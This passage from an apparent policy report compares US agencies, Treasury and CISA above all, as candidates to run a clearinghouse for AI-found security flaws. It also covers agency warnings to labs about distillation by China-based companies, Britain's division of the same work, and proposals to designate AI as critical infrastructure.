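Treasury has some advantages. It already deals regularly with large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos and have the staff and money to act on what it finds. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, was also involved early. In April he and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models, according to Horizon Launchpad. When the order gave the government 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, CISA was short of staff and only just getting access to Mythos. Treasury, with its influential secretary, may have been better placed to persuade companies to join quickly.

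But the clearinghouse also has to serve hospitals, water utilities and volunteers who maintain open-source software, and Treasury has much less experience with them. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who reviewed Amazon's report, says this work depends on trust. Researchers, maintainers and vendors have trusted CERT/CC for decades and have working relationships with CISA, while Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships." Treasury also includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, so a bank that reports its own security flaws may worry about who else in the department will see them.

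Alex Stamos has proposed rebuilding CISA, which Congress chose for this role. His proposal also depends on those relationships, which were stronger in 2024. CISA has since lost many of the people who maintained them, and a new assignment would not by itself restore the frozen partnerships. Even before the cuts, some experts doubted that CISA was good at protecting infrastructure. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy under President Obama, told Axios in May that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to do its usual job of advising the White House.

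The two agencies already share the work, since Gold Eagle passes reports to CISA's disclosure program. The dispute is mostly about who sets the priorities and controls the money. CISA looks like the better agency to run the clearinghouse permanently, because most of the clearinghouse's users aren't banks. But the government should wait to move it until CISA has a confirmed director and enough analysts, because moving it sooner could slow repairs that are already behind.

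### Warnings from agencies to labs

Agencies also pass security information to labs. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that China-based AI companies were systematically copying the abilities of American frontier models through distillation, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

A lab sees only the traffic on its own service. It may notice thousands of accounts asking similar questions, but it can't easily tell who is behind them or whether the same people are also targeting its competitors. NSA may learn this from foreign intelligence, and the FBI from an investigation. Labs probably knew about the general threat already, since Anthropic had complained about it. Details such as payment records, network addresses or typical request patterns would help them more, because a lab could use these to find and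 block the accounts.

The agencies need information from labs too. If one lab reports a suspicious group of accounts, an agency can compare that report with other labs' reports and warn all of them. This is one of the better arguments for a single agency that every lab is used to contacting. The joint warning also shows that CISA still works with NSA and the FBI on some AI threats, even though the task force's public announcements don't mention CISA.

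### How Britain divides the work

Britain divides most of this work between two bodies. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests models and their safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, deals with software flaws and cyberattacks and advises the public and companies on security.

In the water utility example, a British lab would report the jailbreak to the institute and the flaw to NCSC. It would still have to make two reports, but it could more easily work out where to send them.

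The drawback of this simplicity is that NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. Like NSA, GCHQ collects foreign communications and sometimes keeps flaws secret so that it can use them. GCHQ says its default is to disclose flaws, but companies have to trust it to weigh defenders' interests fairly. American companies can at least report to CISA, a civilian agency, although its parent department passes some reports on to the Department of War.

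Britain also has fewer decisions to coordinate, because most frontier labs are American and British officials have less power over their releases. The United States probably can't copy the whole British system, but it could copy the clear split between one office for models and another for software.

### Proposals to change the US system

In May, former CISA director Jen Easterly called on the government to empower the agency to work with labs, cloud providers, software vendors and allies to find and fix the most serious flaws. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wants CISA to help federal agencies find flaws, install patches and choose technology. Both ideas fit CISA's existing role, so they depend mainly on staffing and White House support.

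Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit that called for the testing framework's release, went further in August, proposing that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. The new sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centers, AI chips and the platforms that serve models to customers.

The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA manages eight of them. Designation as critical infrastructure can give companies free help responding to attacks, security software and up-to-date threat intelligence. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that many industries now depend on a handful of models, so one attack could spread across several sectors. Maksimov prefers CISA because it already coordinates across agencies and industries. She also considers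 the buildings and equipment that support AI very vulnerable. Iranian drones have attacked Amazon's data centers.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, agrees that frontier models will probably become critical infrastructure one day, but expects agencies to fight over which one leads. Commerce and Treasury have been more prominent in AI policy under Trump, and every agency would have to accept CISA's lead. Hayden says it was just as complicated to find an agency to take responsibility for the space industry, which has sought its own designation. Kolasky adds that the 16 existing sectors vary widely in how well they work, so adding another wouldn't guarantee good coordination.

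The designation would do more to protect labs from attack than to organize what they report. It could get Anthropic better warnings about spies trying to steal its model weights, but it wouldn't settle whether labs should report a jailbreak to CISA, CAISI or NSA. CISA's director could also use ANCHOR-CI to add individual labs to an existing sector, which would be quicker than creating a new one.

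The agencies could improve reporting without waiting for a new sector. They could publish one form and one phone number for urgent AI findings, along with a list of which agency receives each kind. CISA would be a sensible agency to run this because the 2015 act already protects reports sent through its parent department. It would need staff on duty at night and on weekends, and each agency would have to agree on how quickly it would respond.
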